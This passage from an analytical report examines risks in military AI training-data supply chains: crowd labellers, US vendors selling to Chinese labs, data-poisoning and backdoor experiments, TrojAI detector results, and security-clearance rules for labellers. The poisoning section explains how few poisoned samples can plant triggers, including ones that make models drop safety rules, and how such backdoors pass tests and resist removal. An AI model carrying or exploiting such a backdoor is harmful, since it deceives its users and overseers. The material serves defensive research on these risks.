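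Only someone who knows the language can catch such an error, and Appen took on Somali because so little material existed. A former employee who managed its Somali teams, called Will in the article, recalled that the only dictionary they could find was from Italian to Somali, and that they had to standardise the spelling themselves. Ismail says inaccurate transcripts came back to him, so somebody was checking them. The Bureau reports no sabotage, but a false transcript could easily pass for an honest mishearing, since Ismail also describes muffled voices and sentences he had to play three or four times.

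### GeoHIVE's satellite images

Ismail could tell little about the purpose of his recordings, but Krystal Kauffman, an American who labelled images on Amazon's crowdwork marketplace Mechanical Turk, could guess at the purpose of her work. In *Done Data Work?*, Kauffman (2026) describes tasks from a requester named GeoHIVE, which had joined the marketplace in 2015. She qualified for them in late 2016 and at first searched satellite and aerial images for whales and nesting cranes, marked tortoises in the Galápagos and picked out solar panels in obviously American neighbourhoods. She had studied geology and enjoyed the work.

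Several years later Kauffman took on a task that involved marking border crossings. The examples showed footpaths and single tyre tracks in a sandy area with low shrubs, but the instructions did not give the location or the purpose. Each set of 10 to 15 images paid between 25 and 65 cents. She completed a few sets, then stopped doing GeoHIVE's tasks altogether because she suspected that the customer wanted to catch people. She and other workers looked into GeoHIVE and found that it belonged to Maxar, a satellite-image firm whose intelligence division is now called Vantor. Maxar had contracts with the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and in 2022 it signed a $202 million contract to serve nine US government agencies. Poulson also found Maxar among the subcontractors in the records of Project Maven.

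Kauffman is a reliable source on what the tasks contained and how much a worker could find out, but she is guessing about the customer. A map of desert tracks could serve a border force, an army, a relief agency or a road planner, and she considered some of the innocent explanations. She is less careful when she writes that Appen's workers contributed to systems used for surveillance of Palestine and Venezuela. The Bureau established only that Rivet Joints had flown near both places and that Appen had once supplied data for a project connected with the aircraft.

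Whoever the customer was, anyone with the right qualification on Mechanical Turk could learn from the task that somebody was looking for informal crossings in a desert. They could also learn which traces on the ground counted as a crossing, and the example images would have been useful to a smuggler.

### Whether secrecy protects the customer

According to Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive*, platforms often give projects only a nickname or a brief description, and workers must often sign a non-disclosure agreement when they accept a task. This secrecy gives the data some protection, as it did for Google's Maven images. It protected Ismail's transcripts fairly well, since they revealed little even to someone who spent hours on them. It protected GeoHIVE's images less well, because the instructions hinted at the purpose and workers identified the company behind the name by doing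 some research, which a non-disclosure agreement doesn't prevent.

Appen also kept its own staff uninformed. All nine former managers interviewed by the Bureau said the company closely guarded the details of its military projects. Will knew that some of his projects were for military agencies, but did not always know why a client needed the data. On one project he felt he was "part of a war somewhere" and could not get further answers. A manager in that position can't judge whether a project needs workers with verified identities, and will probably treat a strange pattern of errors as poor work. Informing managers would carry much less risk than informing gig workers, because managers are few and their employer can vet them.

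The same secrecy can hide a hostile customer. GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South* describes a 2024 investigation in which the Bureau found that gig workers in East Africa and South Asia had unknowingly helped build AI systems used to suppress dissent in Russia. An American military supplier and a Russian customer may therefore hire from the same group of people, perhaps at the same time. A foreign intelligence service could also post a paid survey asking Somali transcribers to describe the recordings they had worked on. No such case has come to light, but workers used to unexplained tasks would have little reason to find the questions odd.

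Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labellers Association, told the Bureau that companies should disclose who the work is for and what its purpose is. As with Maven's crowd workers, this would also inform any spy on an open platform. Kauffman accepts that some work has to be secret. She proposes instead that platforms add a checkbox for workers to opt out of projects for weapons or surveillance systems. Platforms already ask workers which devices they own and which music they like, and use the answers to choose their tasks.

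Such a box would improve security by filtering out honest workers who object to military work, some of whom would otherwise discover the purpose halfway through. Kauffman stopped when that happened, but an angrier person might have started to mark the wrong places or published the images. The box wouldn't stop spies, who would leave it unticked. The platform would need to know which tasks were military in order to filter them, so a few more people would share the secret. That seems a minor drawback, particularly as the platform could then check more carefully who takes those tasks. Keeping workers uninformed may be enough protection for material that would do no harm in public, but where disclosure would do harm, the customer needs to know who the workers are.

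### American data in Chinese laboratories

On 5 August 2026 Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a summary in the Bosnian edition, Forbes BiH, names Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing among the sellers. The buyers include Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance. These vendors recruit programmers, doctors, financiers and other specialists to write difficult problems and grade models' answers. Some of the resulting datasets are "off-the-shelf" products that a vendor can sell to several laboratories.

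The $500 million is a rough estimate. Roko's Basilisk's *The $500M Side Door*, a newsletter article about the investigation, attributes it to two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who relied on market-size estimates from Tencent and ByteDance executives. AfterQuery gets at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Chinese customers provided about 2 per cent of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which would be $40 million a year at the $2 billion annual rate that Townhall, a conservative news site, reports. Together, these amounts are less than a fifth of the $500 million. Surge, Turing and smaller vendors would have to account for the rest, and there are no public figures for their Chinese sales.

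Mercor declined to comment to Forbes, and Surge and AfterQuery said they do not disclose their customers. According to Roko's Basilisk, none of them denied doing business with Chinese laboratories, which US rules permit. Later that month, none of the four companies answered questions from the New York Post.

ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* provides some separate evidence of the sales. It identifies at least nine American companies that sell to Chinese laboratories. ChinaTalk saw data showing that Mercor had sold software-engineering training products to Alibaba, and a source at a Chinese laboratory told ChinaTalk that the laboratory buys from Mercor. On Surge, the paper cites Forbes and the research firm SemiAnalysis, which name Tencent, Z.ai and Moonshot AI as customers. It describes ChinaTalk's own evidence about Tencent as only a possible indication.

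Surge's military work is better documented. Townhall reports that, according to federal records, Surge worked with the Air Force on an AI system that searches and summarises intelligence reports, and with the Army on AI-assisted data labelling. Both contracts were small, according to *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) that also draws on Forbes. Mercor told its staff in late July that it had won a federal contract, but the reports do not name the agency or describe the work. They also don't identify any military contract at AfterQuery or Turing, so Surge is the only vendor documented as working for both the US military and Chinese laboratories.

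Tencent is the most sensitive of Surge's reported customers because the Pentagon designated it a "Chinese military company" in 2025. Tencent disputes the designation. Even if the designation is correct, it does not show that Tencent used anything it bought from Surge for military purposes.

### What a shared supplier could pass on

No one has reported that Surge gave Army or Air Force material to another customer. Consumer Action for a Strong Economy (CASE), a free-market advocacy group that campaigns against the sales, objects to the relationship with Tencent whether or not classified information was involved. What else could reach a Chinese customer through a shared supplier depends partly on what the laboratories are buying.

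Much of it consists of reinforcement-learning environments. ChinaTalk's example is a copy of PowerPoint in which a model practises making slides. The vendor also supplies a scoring guide, which it may hire consultants or designers to help produce. The model attempts the task many times and gradually improves as high-scoring attempts are rewarded. Bugs in the copy or mistakes in the guide can waste a lot of computing time, so Chinese laboratories reportedly buy products that OpenAI or Anthropic have already used, knowing that they work.

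Knowledge of this kind is general and comes from civilian professionals, but it can still be useful to an army. Before a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Tencent had drawn up a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI, and ChinaTalk points out that a coding environment also trains a model to find weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. That gives Washington a reason to consider export limits, and the reason would be just as good if Surge had never worked for the Pentagon. Barring Surge from military contracts would not stop its sales to Tencent.

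The experience that a vendor's staff gain is more important for the security of military data. American laboratories may pay four or five times as much for an exclusive product. The vendor then can't resell it, but its staff remember which mistakes to avoid when they build something similar for the next customer. Surge advertises this experience. ChinaTalk found that its website offers environments "built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work".

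To train a system like the Air Force's summariser, somebody has to decide what an analyst needs from a summary and which omissions are serious. If Surge's staff helped to write those rules, they could write better ones for a Chinese customer who wanted its own reports summarised. That customer would get a better tool without learning what the Air Force's reports contained. Labelling could be riskier, because an employee might remember a targeting project's class list. Public accounts of Surge's Army contract do not specify what the labels were for.

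On this evidence, a shared supplier mainly transfers general expertise. Surge's military contracts were small, and a company worth about $25 billion has presumably learned far more from its commercial customers. The risk to military information would increase if the same employees served both the military and Chinese customers. A contracting officer could ask about this before signing and require separate teams.

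Financial dependence on Chinese customers is a further concern. According to ChinaTalk, they provide half of AfterQuery's revenue and 2 per cent of Mercor's. Mercor could easily refuse to give these customers details of how it works or for whom, but AfterQuery would find it hard to refuse.

### The demand that suppliers choose

*Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) reported that Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas and former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, thinks the companies must stop working for China if they want government contracts. In his own words, McCaul objected more narrowly to contractors that help a "Pentagon-designated Chinese military company" to build better AI. Under that standard, a vendor could keep any Chinese customer not on the Pentagon's list, and whether Surge had to give up a major client would depend on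 the outcome of the dispute over Tencent's listing.

Chinese media presented the demand as a political attack on normal trade. *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety*, an article in the state-owned Global Times, describes the business as cooperation based on cost, quality and efficiency. It adds that Chinese companies can in turn offer cheap, large-scale annotation. This is unlikely to reassure a military customer, because it means labelling work can also move to China. Beijing may be less relaxed about the trade than the newspaper suggests, since Chinese regulators have reportedly discussed limiting exports of training data.

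The data consultant Sean Cai told Forbes that restrictions on sales to Chinese customers would damage open-source AI in the United States, because only the two or three richest laboratories could afford to build their own expert networks. His reasoning seems to be that vendors can develop more datasets when they can sell each one several times. If vendors lost their Chinese customers, smaller American laboratories might have to pay more or do without.

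McCaul's demand does not appear to have led to a bill by early December 2026. In November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report that mainly concerned a ban on Chinese AI models in government systems. They also raised concerns about American labelling companies that supply Chinese developers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026) says the committees recommended that Congress examine these sales. CASE wants Congress to consider targeted restrictions on advanced training products. At a minimum, it says, contractors that do sensitive AI work for the government should have to disclose their Chinese customers and face additional scrutiny. Disclosure would at least give contracting officers information that the companies now keep private.

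Max Fenkell works for Scale AI, a competitor that would gain if Surge lost its defence work. He writes that Scale does not sell data to Chinese laboratories or train models for them, that it took this position in its earliest days, and that it has turned down revenue as a result. But tportal's *Startup koji radi s američkim ministarstvom obrane potiho raskinuo ugovor s TikTokom*, citing an earlier Forbes investigation, reports that Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, pushed through a contract with TikTok in autumn 2022 despite objections from his own managers. The initial project was worth less than $1 million and was meant to give TikTok's advertisers new insights. Scale ended it within a month, after Forbes reported that ByteDance had planned to track Americans' locations through the app. Wang said that no data or money had changed hands.

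Bill Evanina, a former head of US counterintelligence, called working with TikTok a bad decision for a defence contractor. He also said a company could earn ten times as much from ByteDance as from the Pentagon. If that is roughly true of Tencent, a vendor with a few small Army and Air Force contracts might respond to McCaul's demand by giving up the military work.

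## What tampered training data can do: the experimental evidence

Google's crowd workers, Appen's transcribers and Surge AI's staff may have had the chance to alter data for a military customer, but nobody has shown that any of them did. Most of what the public knows about the effects of tampering comes from experiments in which researchers poison their own data, train a model on it and measure what happens.

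### How false examples change a model

A model contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Each training example changes them slightly to make the model more likely to give the answer on the example's label, whether or not the label is correct. After many rounds, the model gives the answers that best fit the labels overall.

False labels do less damage when they are scattered at random than when they are concentrated on one kind of image. Suppose a random tenth of the missile launchers in a dataset are labelled "lorry". The model will learn to give launchers a 90 per cent probability of being launchers, so it will still choose the right answer. If the mislabelled tenth are instead the launchers photographed in snow, the model will learn to use snow as a clue and classify launchers in snow as lorries. It will stay accurate everywhere else, so a test with few snowy pictures would barely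 show the fault.

Such a fault can also arise by accident. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls these accidental shortcuts "natural trojans" and gives the example of a model that always associates cows with grass. It is the final report of TrojAI, the US intelligence community's research programme on backdoors.

A deliberate backdoor works in much the same way, except that the model responds to a trigger the attacker chose instead of to snow. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe a 2017 experiment in which a model mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a yellow square on it.

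Researchers judge a backdoor by its attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour, and by clean accuracy, which is the model's performance on inputs without the trigger. *Diversity Matters* (2026), a paper on planting backdoors with little data, counts an attack as successful only if the trigger works and clean accuracy stays close to that of a normally trained model. An ordinary acceptance test measures only clean accuracy, so a backdoored model can pass it.

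### What a labeller can alter

In label flipping, the simplest form of tampering, the attacker changes only the labels, for example by marking a harmless file as malicious. Any labeller could do this. *Diversity Matters* and *BadPatches* (2025), which studies image classifiers, assume an attacker who can alter both the pictures and their labels in a limited part of the dataset. Neither attacker needs to control training or know exactly how the customer's model works. A labeller whose software only allows drawing boxes and choosing classes could not change the pictures, but a company that stores or cleans them could.

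Even labellers who are restricted to their labelling tools could plant a backdoor. Smith and Ingram cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers planted one by changing only the labels.

Other attacks leave every label correct. For one set of tests, TrojAI's staff altered some of the harmless files in a collection of PDFs, then trained malware detectors on the collection. The altered files were still harmless and labelled as such, so a second labeller would have found no mistake. An army that reviews its labellers carefully but never examines its data-cleaning tools would be exposed to this kind of attack.

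Much of the labelling for language models consists of choosing the better of two answers. Reese and colleagues cite an experiment in which falsifying about 5 per cent of these choices taught models of up to 13 billion parameters to drop their safety rules whenever a secret phrase appeared. In another experiment, which used a different training method, falsifying 0.5 per cent was enough to cause harmful behaviour.

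Researchers have also planted backdoors in AI agents, models that operate websites and other software for a user. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes agents trained on recordings of completed tasks. When 454 of the recordings, or 1 per cent, were poisoned, the backdoor worked 99.1 per cent of the time. The compromised agents completed normal tasks as often as clean ones, so a customer who monitored only their performance would have had no reason to suspect them. The paper also considers an attacker who tampers with the environment where the vendor makes the recordings, without touching the dataset itself. Surge and its competitors sell broadly similar practice environments.

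### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. On that assumption, poisoning would become harder as models grew, because the largest models learn from so much text that even 0.1 per cent would be impractical to control.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a study by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and generally gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase.

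One hundred poisoned documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this dilution made almost no difference. The effect was measured by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger was considered a noticeable failure, and the increase in the poisoned models exceeded 200.

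They found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. They also tested fine-tuning, the later, smaller round of training that adapts a model to a purpose. In those tests, a backdoor made two commercial models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. When the researchers raised the number of clean examples for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones.

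The fine-tuning result is probably the most relevant to the armed forces, which are more likely to adapt a commercial model than to train one from scratch. Souly and colleagues note that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary might infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less than that of poisoning public web pages.

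The planted behaviours were simple. An analyst who received a page of gibberish would notice and complain. An adversary would gain more from a model that wrote fluent intelligence summaries but left out one unit. The study did not test whether planting such a complex behaviour would take more examples. In an older experiment that it cites, 100 poisoned examples were enough to plant a slightly more complex behaviour, in which the model treated chosen words and phrases as negative.

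The study also did not establish that a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later ones. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. But Reese and colleagues cite an experiment in which poison making up 0.1 per cent of the initial training data still had measurable effects after later safety training, for three of the four behaviours tested. In another experiment, trying to train a backdoor away sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger better, which hid the behaviour without removing it. Souly and colleagues call the evidence on whether backdoors persist inconclusive. Their largest model is also small by the standards of today's commercial systems, so applying their findings to those systems requires extrapolation.

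### One labeller's share of a million labels

A labeller who marks 400 objects a day for 50 working days would produce 20,000 labels, or 2 per cent of a dataset with a million. Whether that labeller could plant a backdoor alone depends on whether the attack requires a share of the data or a fixed number of examples. The percentages in the table are the 5 per cent from the human-feedback experiment, the 1 per cent from *Malice in Agentland* and the 0.1 per cent that researchers used to assume. The last row uses the fixed number of examples from Souly and colleagues.

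| Poison needed | False labels in 1 million | Share of this worker's labels | False labels in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 50,000 | More than the worker produced | 500,000 |
| 1 per cent | 10,000 | 50 per cent | 100,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1,000 | 5 per cent | 10,000 |
| 250 examples | 250 | 1.25 per cent | 250 |

If harm depends on the proportion of false labels, a large dataset is harder for one worker to poison. An attack that needs 5 per cent of labels to be false would require the worker to have at least two accomplices. At 1 per cent, half of the worker's own labels would have to be false, which even a casual reviewer should notice. Expanding the dataset to 10 million labels would make both attacks far too large for one person.

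If harm depends on a fixed number of false labels, one worker could cause it by adding five a day, and enlarging the dataset would not help. A reviewer who checked 1,000 of that worker's labels would find about a dozen false ones, which would look like ordinary carelessness. Hiring more labellers would increase the danger, because each new worker could also do this alone.

Souly and colleagues did not test image labels, so their figure of 250 poisoned documents can't be assumed to hold for labels. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words), whereas a label is a box and a class name, which gives the model far less to learn from. The number of labels needed to poison a vehicle finder could be much higher and would vary with the trigger and the model.

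An attacker who wants to degrade the model in general has to outweigh the correct labels, so the proportion of poisoned examples should matter. For a backdoor, the number of poisoned examples may matter instead, because almost no clean example contains the trigger and there is little to outweigh. A programme office would therefore be unwise to rely on the size of its dataset to protect against backdoors.

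An attack's chance of success also depends on how the platform assigns images. If it assigns them at random, this worker will see only about 20 of the 1,000 examples in a rare class, probably too few for most attacks. If it assigns them by location, the worker might label nearly every picture of one air base.

### Poison spread across suppliers

Military models often combine data and software from several companies, and recent papers examine what happens when only some of the sources are bad. *ProtegoFed* (2026) studies federated training, in which several organisations each train a copy of a model on their own data and a server merges the copies. Allies who can't share raw footage might want to train this way. The participants in the paper's scenario are all honest, but some have unknowingly collected poisoned examples from a malicious supplier. Clean examples outnumber poisoned ones across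 the whole group, but poisoned ones may dominate one participant's data. That participant can't find the poisoned examples by looking for unusual ones, because the clean examples may be the unusual ones in its data.

This problem would be worse if an attack's success depended only on the total number of poisoned examples. Then 25 from each of ten suppliers could do as much as 250 from one, and an inspector who checked each supplier separately would have fewer to find in each.

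The organisation that merges the copies could also be hostile. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) tests a server that poisons the merged model just before release, without access to the participants' data. The attackers tried artificial questions and answers, public data from the same field and, for comparison, data like the participants' own. Only the last produced a backdoor that worked almost every time while keeping normal performance close to a clean model's. Resemblance to the real data mattered more than the amount of poison, so keeping training data secret also gives some protection against tampering.

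A supplier can pass on a backdoor without supplying any data. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) considers developers who train a "student" model with guidance from a "teacher" model that someone else published. The attacker controls only the teacher, and does not set the student's training or directly give it false labels. Background checks on the student's labellers would not address this risk. The danger can also arise after training. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) split a hidden behaviour between two deployment files, neither of which looked suspicious alone.

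### How well TrojAI's detectors worked

TrojAI began in 2019 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It dealt with cases where a buyer receives a finished model and can't see how it was trained. An armed service that buys from an AI company is often in this position. The programme mostly left aside the separate problem of finding poisoned items in a dataset.

Test teams from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other institutions built 19,264 models and planted backdoors in about half. Contracted researchers wrote detection programs and submitted them as sealed packages. NIST ran the programs on machines without internet access, against models the researchers had never seen. This prevented anyone from adjusting a detector by hand during the test.

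Most of the detectors used one of two methods. Weight analysis searches a model's parameters for statistical oddities without running the model. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to reconstruct an input that sets off the backdoor. This takes much more computing than weight analysis. The table gives results from several rounds of tests. A score of 1.00 means the detector rated every backdoored model as more suspicious than every clean one, and 0.50 is no better than guessing. The weight-analysis scores are for one team's method, and the trigger-inversion scores are for methods from two other teams.

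| Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Android malware detection, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detection of hostile network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | No score listed | 1.00 |

Object detection is the closest of these to the vehicle finder, and its score of 0.93 is good. But about half the models in the tests had backdoors, and a real buyer would expect very few. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. An army that screened 1,000 models, one of them backdoored, would get about 100 false alarms and still have a one-in-ten chance of missing the backdoored model. Natural trojans make this worse, since a detector may correctly find a strange weakness that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues describe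 false positives as a persistent challenge.

The perfect score for language models calls for more caution, because the test set contained only 12 models and their backdoors made them produce a fixed sentence. One of the winning detectors searches for such a sentence, so it might find nothing in a model that had learned to play down one kind of threat. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security challenge, and the largest they tested had 9 billion parameters.

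Weaker backdoors can also be harder to detect. To qualify for that round, a backdoor had to work more than 95 per cent of the time. The test teams later tried the four perfect detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and in the worst case performance fell roughly to guessing. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions, weaker backdoors made little difference to most detectors. The size of the problem is uncertain because the comparison included so few language models. A less reliable trigger could still be useful to an enemy with hundreds of vehicles, who might be satisfied with hiding half of them.

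Detectors generally worked best on the kinds of model their makers had prepared them for. Adapting a detector from image models to text models took substantial extra work, and a detector that had done well could perform worse when NIST changed how it trained the models. Weight analysis also became less reliable as models grew. An army would therefore have to test a detector on models like its own before trusting the result.

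Removing a backdoor proved harder than finding one. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the share of the attack's success it eliminated by the share of normal performance the model kept, so a repair that achieved 90 per cent on both would score 0.81. On image classifiers, the best method that Reese and colleagues describe scored at least 0.94. On language models, the leading entry scored about 0.52, and the trigger still worked in roughly two-thirds of tests. Even after a successful repair, the defender can't be certain that no backdoor remains.

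### Known cases and the theft objection

Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild." Their survey of real-world threats includes no case of an insider poisoning a military dataset. They also ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. These findings are only moderately reassuring, because the detectors have the limits described above and a military that found a backdoor might keep it secret.

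The insider cases in their survey mostly involved theft. Former Tesla engineers allegedly took code for the company's driver-assistance system to a Chinese firm. US prosecutors charged a Google employee with taking AI trade secrets to start a company in China, and Yahoo sued an engineer over stolen source code. The exception is an intern at ByteDance, who allegedly sabotaged the training of a model by altering code. That case was commercial and did not involve false labels, but it suggests that even a junior employee can interfere with training.

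These cases support the objection that an adversary would rather steal than tamper. A spy who photographs a class list learns something the same day, while a saboteur needs the false labels to get past reviewers and their effect to survive retraining. Someone must then put the trigger in front of the right sensor at the right time. Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories add that many academic attacks may fail under real conditions. They consider ordinary cyber attacks often more practical for an intruder who already has access to the system. Theft also remains possible after training, since researchers have reconstructed recognisable faces from a finished face-recognition model.

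But a working backdoor would give an attacker more than stolen data would. An army that learns its enemy can recognise its launchers still has to hide them, whereas a backdoor would hide them from the enemy's model. Even a single use in the first hours of a war might justify years of preparation. If the finding in *When the Aggregator Cheats* holds for military models, stolen data could also help a saboteur by showing what realistic poisoned data should look like.

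Theft is still a more likely threat from an individual labeller than tampering, because it requires less skill and has happened repeatedly in the AI industry. Limiting what each worker can see and checking who the workers are would reduce both risks. Guarding against tampering also requires having different people label the same items and keeping a lasting record of who set each label, because the damage may not appear until long after the worker has left.

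## Labelling by security-cleared staff: the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's contract

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which now runs Maven's imagery work, buys its labels from a company that hires only US citizens as labellers and has them work in its own offices. Unlike the anonymous platform that Google used in 2017, such a company knows who is labelling the images, but it has far fewer people to choose from, and many must wait months for a clearance.

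### The Sequoia contract

NGA (2024) invited bids in September 2024 for Sequoia, its largest labelling effort up to then, with a ceiling of $708 million over up to seven years. One company wins the right to all the orders, and the agency pays only for what it orders. The labels help Maven's models to detect, track and classify objects in imagery. The contract also covers language processing and automating office work. NGA posted the full request on a classified website, so a labelling company without access to classified systems could not read all of it.

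The agency chose Enabled Intelligence, a venture-funded startup founded in 2020 in Falls Church, Virginia. The agency awarded the contract in September 2025 but announced it only in November, after a government shutdown, according to Bloomberg's *Scale AI Loses to Smaller Startup in Bid for US Intel Work* (2025). Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) reported that the contract has a three-year base period and one four-year option. NGA officials call it the US government's largest AI labelling project to date, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract* (2025).

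The company's announcement, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *Enabled Intelligence secures NGA SEQUOIA contract*, lists BAE Systems, Vantor, Whiteboard Federal "and others" as partners, so the public list is incomplete, as it was for Maven. Vantor used to be part of Maxar, which owned GeoHIVE, but nobody has reported that Vantor uses crowd workers for Sequoia, and it may only supply images.

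In August 2026 Enabled Intelligence added Seekr, an AI software company, as a subcontractor. Seekr will build AI agents for both labelling and quality assurance, according to Intelligence Community News' *Enabled Intelligence partners with Seekr on NGA, other IC contracts*. Edwards (2026), in *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA*, reported that the subcontract covers Enabled Intelligence's whole national security portfolio. Clearance investigators can vet Seekr's engineers, but a security clearance does not cover the agents they build. If the same kind of agent both proposes labels and helps check them, the check may miss the mistakes that kind of agent tends to make.

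### Labellers, offices and reviewers

Enabled Intelligence does all its labelling in-house. Observer's *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI* puts its staff at more than 130, of whom 60 per cent are neurodivergent. Chief executive Peter Kant believes that many autistic people are particularly good at close visual work. Under Sequoia, the company's staff will label aircraft and other military equipment, wildfire damage and changes to coastlines. More than half of the company's work is for government programmes, and the rest is for commercial clients.

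Recruits take an online labelling test and usually attend a boot camp. Melwood (2025), a charity that trains people with disabilities, counted over 130 boot-camp graduates. They had practised on railway tracks, vehicles and aircraft in satellite images. The company has also opened an office in St. Louis, where NGA has a new campus. *AI startup seeks neurodiverse workforce in downtown St. Louis* (Wyman) reports that Kant expected to create about 50 jobs there.

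Some labellers start without a clearance. Enabled Intelligence's *Geospatial AI Data Annotator*, a 2026 advertisement for a job in its St. Louis office, offers $20 an hour for work on "unclassified, sensitive, and classified data". Applicants must be US citizens and eligible for a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), intelligence that the government restricts further to approved groups. Being eligible means only that they could expect to pass. Apprentices need only be eligible for the lower Secret level, according to Enabled Intelligence's *Data Annotator Apprenticeship*.

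An earlier Bloomberg feature, written when the company had 25 employees, describes one of them outlining a Tu-160, a Russian strategic bomber, in satellite images for a US intelligence agency. The company still hoped to get clearances for much of its workforce. The images were presumably unclassified, since a reporter could watch, so a labeller without a clearance could have done this job.

The reviewers need stronger credentials. Enabled Intelligence's *Geospatial Imagery Analysis SME* (2026) specifies an active Top Secret clearance and at least five years as an imagery analyst. A quality-control analyst checks the labeller's work, and one of these reviewers then checks the quality control before delivery. The contracts require at least 95 per cent accuracy.

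That standard leaves room for sabotage. A labeller who enters five false labels among 400 a day has an error rate of 1.25 per cent, so a batch could contain all five and still pass. The experts also record patterns of error, so they are more likely to notice if all the false labels concern the same type of vehicle.

In July 2026, before the subcontract, Seekr and Enabled Intelligence announced a partnership meant to link labelled material to identified workers instead of anonymous contractors (Lagonsin, 2026, *Seekr & Enabled Intelligence tie up on AI data scrutiny*). That link would help an investigator who traced a suspicious result to one person's labels, if the agents' changes were logged separately.

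### How the government clears a company

A company that works with classified information needs a facility clearance for the organisation and personal clearances for the individuals involved. *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors* (Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. A government body or an already cleared prime contractor must sponsor each company, including subcontractors, as companies can't apply on their own. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then examines the company's structure and business integrity and processes its key managers for clearances.

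DCSA also looks for foreign ownership, control or influence. The company declares its foreign interests on a standard form, which asks about shareholders, directors, debts and income. The form also asks whether any single foreign customer provides 5 per cent or more of the company's revenue. AfterQuery, which reportedly gets half its revenue from Chinese customers, would have to disclose a good deal on this form if it sought a facility clearance.

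Foreign ownership does not always disqualify a company. BAE Systems' American subsidiary belongs to a British group, but it does classified work under a special security agreement, which puts cleared American directors on its board and limits what the parent can see. Foreign investment in a venture-funded startup can be less obvious, because each new round may bring in foreign money through a fund.

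A company that works only at a government site or another contractor's cleared site can hold a "non-possessing" clearance, which lets its staff see classified material but not keep any at their own office. Enabled Intelligence has instead built areas for classified work, which is more expensive.

### How the government clears a person

The employer sponsors the worker, who must need access to classified information for a particular job. The worker fills out a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check the answers against records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know them.

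An adjudicator then decides whether to trust the person with classified information, using 13 government guidelines in force since 2017. Four concern loyalty and outside pressure: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities. Seven cover money, alcohol, drugs, crime, sexual behaviour, psychological conditions and personal conduct. The remaining two cover how the person has handled protected information and used computer systems. A single fact does not normally decide the outcome, because the adjudicator has to weigh how serious and recent it was and what the person has done since.

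Continuous vetting has largely replaced reinvestigating cleared staff every five or ten years. Automated checks of criminal, financial and other records alert the government when, for example, somebody with a clearance is arrested. Cleared staff must also have a need-to-know, meaning that their job requires the particular information, so a labeller cleared to Top Secret has no right to read every Top Secret document.

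Cleared contractors must also run an insider-threat programme under the National Industrial Security Program's operating manual. A senior official collects and reports signs that an employee may be a danger, such as unexplained wealth or repeated attempts to access files unrelated to their job. Cleared employees are trained to recognise these signs, and the contractor must monitor activity on its classified computer systems.

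Most of this falls away when the data is not classified.

| Step | Classified data | CUI | Other unclassified data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship and facility clearance | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Foreign-ownership review | Required | Not automatic | Not automatic |
| Government investigation and adjudication | Required for each person | Not required; the contractor screens staff by its own method | Employer's choice |
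| Continuous vetting by the government | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Limits on who may see the data | Need-to-know | A lawful government purpose | Whatever the contract says |
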